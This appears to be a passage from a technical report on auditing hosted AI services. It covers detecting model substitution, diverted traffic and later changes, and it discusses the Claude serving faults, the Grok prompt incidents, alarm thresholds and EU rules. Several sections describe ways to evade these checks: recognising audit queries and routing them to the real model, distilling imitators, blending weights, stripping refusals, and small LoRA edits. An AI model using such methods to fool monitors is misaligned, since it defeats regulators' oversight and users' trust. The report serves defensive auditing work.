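| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77 / 100 | – | 0 / 55 | 0 / 81 | 2 / 100 |

The 7% for Qwen3-Coder comes from 6 of 84 audits, which is consistent with a true rate of 5%. Across all 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set, *CertClaim* had an average AUC of 0.992, and none of the six older methods averaged more than 0.77.

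The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because most were designed for services where the customer sets the temperature and the system prompt. Recalibrating them for every authorised configuration removed most of the false accusations. Model equality testing then separated every substitute from the five commercial models, but it did worse than guessing on Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals removed. The regulator in C therefore needs prompts close to the line between what M answers and refuses, as well as Wikipedia passages.

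*CertClaim* detected diverted traffic fairly well. When the provider diverted half of it, one batch of tasks caught 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the claimed model, and four batches caught all of them. When the provider of an open model diverted a quarter, one batch caught 71% to 100% of cases and four batches caught 87% to 100%. The hardest case was a service that sent 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's calls to the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. The test caught this only half the time, and extra batches didn't help.

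### What *CertClaim* still gets wrong

An honest provider can fail the check by using a harmless setting that isn't on the list. But adding settings makes it easier for a substitute model to pass, because each one is another configuration it could resemble.

The reference runs also have to match real conditions. In one set of tests, *CertClaim* rejected 25% of honest audits of the official 8-bit version of Qwen3-Coder, probably because the serving software had changed slightly between the reference runs and the audit. The problem affected one configuration, so the overall false-rejection rate for that model remained acceptable.

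Some substitutes are almost indistinguishable from the original. Most of the missed substitutes for Devstral were blends of its weights with those of its predecessor, and no method could detect the blends in which the predecessor made up a quarter or less. If two systems give practically the same replies to the auditor's prompts, no test of those replies can tell them apart, though the systems might behave differently on other prompts.

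The closest copies can also be detected only through the separate queries in the third step. In a simulation where the provider recognised half of those queries and answered them with the real model, detection of the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 100% to 15%. The version without refusals was still detected every time, but its detection rate fell to 25% when the provider recognised all the queries. Lu and colleagues suggest hiding such queries inside ordinary agent sessions.

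A cheaper model can also learn to imitate the original. After training on 8,000 records of Qwen3.5-27B at work, a model a third of its size behaved so similarly that one batch of coding tasks detected it only 2.5% of the time. Four batches detected it 75% of the time, and the separate queries still detected it.

### When the developer's service is the only reference

Anyone can download Qwen3.5-27B and generate reference replies, but M's weights are secret, so the obvious source of reference replies is the developer's own API. Lu and colleagues used the developers' commercial APIs for the five closed models, and they acknowledge that this can show only whether a reseller's service differs from the developer's. It can't detect a change that the developer makes itself.

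If a licensed provider runs the service in C, its replies could match those from the developer's API even though both are running a version that the institute never tested. If the developer serves C directly, the regulator would be comparing the service with itself.

An API name isn't enough to identify the model version either. Lu and colleagues cite a notice in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek said requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" would temporarily go to a newer model, V4.1-Flash. Reference replies collected under the old name during that period would have come from the wrong model.

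### Collecting reference replies in the cleanroom

The institute's enclave could fill this gap, because it holds M's weights and has already checked their hash. It could collect the reference replies at the same time as it runs the secret test:

1. The institute writes a second set of prompts that it can afford to lose. Some are ordinary questions and others are borderline requests that M sometimes refuses. None comes from the secret 600.
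2. The enclave runs M in every authorised configuration, with the same system prompt and filters that customers will get. Each reply should come from a separate request, as it would for a customer. Lu and colleagues found that drawing many replies from one request could distort the reference.
3. The enclave encrypts the replies so that only the institute and the regulator can read them. It signs a hash of the replies together with M's manifest, which proves later that they came from the audited system.
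4. The regulator sends the same prompts to the service in C and compares the replies with each configuration in turn.

If M has six authorised configurations, collecting ten replies to each of 25 prompts from every configuration would produce 1,500 reference replies. At 50 tokens each, that is 75,000 tokens, fewer than the 120,000 in the main test. The provider sees the prompts whenever the regulator uses them, so the institute should collect several sets if the regulator plans to repeat the check. Twelve sets would take 900,000 tokens.

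The parties' terms keep all of M's answers inside the enclave, so they would have to make an exception to let some out. The developer should find this fairly easy to accept, since the answers resemble what any customer could get. The developer should not see the prompts, though, or it could prepare for them.

Stored replies are enough for model equality testing, and LLMmap and KBF could build their fingerprints from replies to their own queries. The rank test would need M again. The regulator could send the service's replies to a new enclave containing M and receive only the 100 shares. This would require the developer's help but not the provider's. The coding tasks in *CertClaim* would be harder to run because M would need its tools inside the enclave.

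None of the papers on these tests reports collecting reference replies this way. The closest design is in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, where an auditor registers a model before its release and later checks it from outside. The auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of tokens for each model, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens slightly more often in the summary of its reasoning. To check the service, the auditor counts the chosen tokens in a summary and compares the count with the usual number for that model.

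That design depends on the provider running the add-on, and it checks only the summary, so another model could have written the answer. Reference replies from the cleanroom would avoid both problems and leave M unchanged. The 2026 pilot with Gemini suggests that getting replies out of the cleanroom is technically feasible, since AVERI's staff received the model's answers from the enclave to grade them. But comparing those answers with ones from Google's public service would have meant sending the service AVERI's unpublished prompts, so the second set of prompts is necessary.

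If the service in C failed against all six configurations, the regulator would have good evidence of a difference but not of its cause. It should then ask the provider which settings it used and have an enclave rerun the suspicious requests on M. A pass would be weaker evidence of a match, particularly if the provider diverted only a few requests. If it diverted 5% of the traffic, the MMD would be 0.25% of its full value, and a test with 250 queries would almost certainly not detect it.

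## Detecting later changes and deciding when an audit lapses

Even if the service in C matches M when the regulator first checks it, the provider could change it that evening, on purpose or by accident, and the institute's violation rate of 2% might no longer apply. Two chatbots changed in this way in 2025, and in both cases the company later explained what had happened.

### Three faults in Claude

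From August to September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers set up for a version that could handle longer texts. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread requests among servers, which made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.
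- On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made improbable tokens too likely. Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some computer code had obvious errors.
- In the same week, new code for picking tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

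Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month and was still rolling out fixes in mid-September. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

Anthropic attributes all three faults to its infrastructure alone, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Comparing the running software and settings with a system manifest would probably have exposed the faults, because each involved a server configuration or code that an earlier audit would not have covered.

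Rerunning random requests on a trusted copy would also have worked. Even when only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a sample of 299 would have had a 91% chance of including one of them. In the worst hour, 18 requests would have been enough for a 95% chance. But the trusted copy must run the audited software. If it ran an exact replica of the provider's current software, it could reproduce the compiler bug, and the outputs would match despite the error.

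The misrouting would have been hard to detect from outside, because when 16% of requests are misrouted, the distance that model equality testing measures is only about 2.6% of its full value. The stray characters would have been much easier to find with a simple script, and Anthropic has since added such a test.

The result would also have depended on which platform and account the regulator used. On Amazon's platform, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. A regulator with one account might therefore have seen the fault constantly or not at all. It should use several accounts, on the platforms that people in C use.

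### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI added an instruction to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that users spotted the change because xAI let them read the system prompt. The company then removed the instruction.

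On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player. xAI said the change had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

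In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot, which had added old instructions, including one to reply "just like a human" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The update was live for 16 hours. In a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The company had also edited Grok's public instructions the previous weekend, which made it harder for outsiders to work out the cause (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025).

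A hash of the weights would presumably not have revealed any of the three changes. A hash of the system prompt would have revealed the first two, provided the software computed it from the text the model received. In July, a hash of the published prompt could have matched even though the upstream code added instructions, so the manifest must also cover the code that assembles the prompt.

Publishing the prompt is not enough either. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes April tests in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed.

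The May change was obvious from outside because it showed up in replies on almost any subject, but the February change affected a narrow topic that a general set of prompts might not have included. Timing would have mattered most in July, when the faulty instructions were live for 16 hours. A daily check would have had a two in three chance of falling within that period, and a weekly check about one in ten. Those instructions were also specific to Grok on X, so tests through xAI's API for software developers could have missed them.

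### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

The regulator therefore needs a check cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues propose sending the letter "x" and asking for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Retraining or quantising a model usually changes most of its weights, so the probabilities shift slightly even for a prompt unrelated to the change. A new system prompt also shifts them, because the model processes it before the "x".

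Even on an unchanged service, the log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

1. Collect ten responses from the day the service matched M, and ten from today.
2. Average each token's log probability within each group. Services report only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token missing from a response gets the lowest value in that response.
3. Compute the average distance between the two sets of averages, where n is the number of different tokens and a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the two averages for token i:

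S = (1/n) Σ |a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>|

4. Get a p-value from a permutation test, as in model equality testing, by repeatedly shuffling the 20 responses into two new groups of ten and recomputing S.

Suppose three tokens averaged −0.70, −1.40 and −2.30 on the first day, and −0.75, −1.35 and −2.30 today. S is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.03, which could easily be noise. If today's averages were −0.40, −1.90 and −2.60, S would be about 0.37.

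Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They compared their method with model equality testing and with a quiz of 100 algebra questions:

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

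Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas model equality testing needed half the weights to be deleted. Log-probability tracking's advantage over the quiz is less certain because the margins of error overlap. The costs assume one response per prompt each hour, so ten responses take ten hours to collect. Sending ten new requests every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

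All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on. One LoRA step moved a model's weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who wanted M to refuse less might well use LoRA, but they would probably have to train much more than the benchmark did, which would make the change easier to detect.

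### What hourly monitoring found

The researchers then watched 189 commercial services for more than four months. Each service was one company's version of one model. They found 37 suspected changes:

| Company | Suspected changes | Combined years of monitoring | Changes per year | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
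| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

If changes arrived at random at the overall rate, a service would have a 58% chance of changing within a year of its audit. But 34 of the 37 changes affected open models, so this estimate may be a poor guide to a closed model such as M.

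No company confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it regularly makes changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The true number of changes could be higher, because the rule for raising an alarm was much stricter than the one used in the laboratory. It compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next 24, and required S to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A single step of fine-tuning would rarely produce such a jump. A series of small changes could also go undetected, since the rule only used responses from the last few days. The regulator in C should therefore also compare each day's responses with those from the day of the first match.

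The method's main limitation is that most services do not report log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a website that gives access to many companies' models, Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from 164 of the 710 services they could reach (23%). A provider could also recognise a lone "x" and send only that request to the real M.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

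At low temperature, such prompts are extremely sensitive. If the model gives two tokens scores that differ by d, and no other token is close, it picks the higher one with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−d/T</sup>)

where T is the temperature. With an exact tie, d is 0 and each token comes up half the time at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the model moves d to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the higher token now comes up 50.5% of the time, and a test would need tens of thousands of replies to notice. At 0.01 it comes up 88% of the time, and at 0.001 practically always. A prompt with a clear winner is useless at low temperature, because the model gives the same answer before and after a small change.

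Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding and variations between batches make near-ties common enough in practice. To find them, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, keeps those that get more than one answer, and collects 50 reference replies to each of five such prompts. Each later check takes only three replies per prompt and measures how far the mix of answers has shifted from the reference replies.

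A simplified version shows why five prompts are better than one. If a prompt is still tied, its three replies will all match by chance a quarter of the time. The probability that this happens for all five prompts at once is (1/4)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.1%. After a change that broke all five ties, the three replies to each prompt would match every time.

In tests on altered versions of nine small models, B3IT detected changes with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. A version of model equality testing at temperature 0 had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

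The researchers also searched for suitable prompts on 131 commercial services, covering 78 models from 34 companies. They found at least one on 73% of the services after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after trying 2,000 and letting some models reason before answering. The services were all cheap, so the method may work less often on expensive ones.

The monitoring trial was smaller, with 53 services checked once a day for 23 days, and it found eight lasting changes. In one of them, requests for an older Mistral model went to a newer and larger one, as Together AI had announced in its public changelog. That announcement is better confirmation than any of the 37 earlier suspected changes received. At those services' prices, hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year per service, and finding the prompts cost less than a cent.

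To use B3IT in C, the regulator would need to set the temperature to 0, but the audited M runs at 0.7, and an ordinary chat app doesn't let users change the temperature. Log probabilities don't depend on temperature. The regulator should also look for near-ties in the service itself, just after the first match, because different GPUs may round a tie differently.

### Setting the threshold for an alarm

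An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, an unchanged service would trigger about 438 false alarms a year, or more than one a day, and staff would soon stop investigating alarms.

To get only one false alarm a year, the threshold has to be 1 in 8,760, or about 0.0001. Ten responses on each side are enough to reach it. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 responses into two groups of ten. Swapping the groups does not change S, so at least two divisions share the highest value, and the lowest possible p-value is 2 in 184,756, or about 0.00001. The test has to go through all the divisions, because 1,000 random shuffles can't measure such a small probability.

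If the regulator watched 189 services and wanted only one false alarm a year across all of them, the threshold would be about 0.0000006. No test with ten responses a side could reach that threshold, however large the change, so the regulator would need 13 responses a side.

Confirming each alarm with a second test is usually better than setting an extreme threshold. Suppose the regulator investigates any p-value below 0.001, which should happen by chance about nine times a year. It immediately collects new responses from another account, compares them with a different reference set, and confirms the alarm only if the new p-value is below 0.01. If the two tests are independent, false alarms fall to about one every 11 years.

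The responses may not be fully independent. The permutation test assumes that they all vary in the same way, but ten requests sent within a minute might all reach the same busy server. This supports using a strict threshold, like the 12 standard deviations in the field study. The regulator should spread its requests over time and across accounts, then run the test for a month while an enclave confirms that the service is unchanged. If the test produces more alarms than expected, the threshold is too loose.

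Waiting too long to confirm a change can mean missing a brief one. The B3IT trial counted a change only if the replies were stable for four days before it and remained different for four days afterwards. That rule would have excluded Grok's 16-hour fault in July. For M, the regulator should confirm a change within the hour and save the replies even if the service returns to normal.

### A real change may not matter

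An alarm is evidence that the service's probabilities have changed, not that M has become more dangerous. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens looked different but had the same probabilities, probably because the company had made a superficial change to the tokeniser. New GPUs can also trigger an alarm. However, a change that affects only requests about poisons might barely alter the reply to "x".

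The Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products that many countries recognise, already has a procedure for handling changes to certified products, called assurance continuity. The vendor writes an impact analysis that lists every change and its effect on the original evidence. If the certification body agrees that the effects are minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's records without a new evaluation. A major change requires re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse results that still apply. The EU's version also allows for reassessing unchanged products that may face new kinds of attack.

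Medical regulators can approve some changes in advance. In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 the law has allowed the maker to include a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what could go wrong. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. For software that reads X-rays, the plan might permit retraining on more images as long as accuracy stays above a set level, but not the addition of a new disease.

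M's authorised configurations are a stricter version of this idea, because the institute tests each one before anyone uses it. Neither scheme relies on the size of a change, since one altered line in a firewall's code or one added sentence in M's system prompt can be major.

### What EU rules require after an update

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply with the Act's additional duties. Developers who follow it give the AI Office a Model Report that describes the versions on the market, includes the system prompt, and explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable.

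The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident and better methods of evaluation. If a deliberate change has this effect, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The developer should normally give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it.

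A developer's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months. Exceptions apply, for example, if a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed or if a more capable model will replace it within a month. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance.

These rules would cover a decision to retrain M to refuse far fewer dangerous requests. They are less useful for accidents like those at Anthropic and xAI, because a company can't assess a change it doesn't know it made. The developer is also the first to judge whether a change is material, and it reports to the AI Office, not to the regulator in C. The regulator must therefore still rely on its own terms, which require the developer and the provider to report changes.

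If a licensed provider in C alters M, a separate test determines whether the provider takes on a model developer's legal duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold as one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm summary, calls this an indicative criterion and notes that the resulting duties cover only the modification. If M took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the provider would have to use more than 10<sup>25</sup> to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning M to refuse less would take a tiny fraction of that, so the threshold is a poor guide to whether the audit still applies.

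### From an alarm to a decision

After a confirmed alarm, the regulator in C could respond in stages:

1. Ask. The provider has one working day to say what changed, when, and for which users. The regulator keeps the replies that triggered the alarm.
2. Compare manifests. The provider supplies a new signed manifest from the running service. If it matches an authorised configuration, the regulator records the change and collects new reference responses. If nothing in the manifest has changed, the regulator has an enclave rerun recent requests, because a fault like Claude's may lie in a part that the manifest does not cover.
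3. Rerun part of the test. This suits new serving software or hardware that should not affect M's behaviour. Besides comparing token probabilities on public prompts, an enclave runs 100 of the 600 secret ones.
4. Rerun the whole test. The regulator does this for any change to the weights, system prompt or filters, and whenever the partial test gives a worrying result.
5. Withdraw the finding. The regulator does this if the new version fails its pass mark, or if the provider refuses to explain the change or allow a new test.

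The partial test can reveal a serious problem quickly but cannot rule out a smaller one. If M's violation rate were still 2%, six or more violations in 100 prompts would occur only about 1.5% of the time, so that result should lead to a full test. But if the rate had doubled to 4%, six or more would still occur only about one time in five. The regulator should never use the partial test alone to approve a change that might affect refusals.

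The regulator can sometimes act before asking questions. If the service suddenly began giving out instructions for making poisons, for example, the regulator should suspend the finding immediately and investigate afterwards. The provider could not advertise the audit during a suspension. Withdrawing the finding would mean that the regulator no longer applied the institute's result to the service on sale. The result would still be true of the tested version of M, which produced 12 violations in 600 answers.

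The finding should also expire after a fixed period, even if monitoring detects no change, because monitoring will miss some changes and users may discover new ways around M's refusals. Six months would be a reasonable starting point, in line with the EU code. When the finding expires, the institute should write some new prompts even if M is unchanged, because the original 600 would barely test M against tricks invented since.
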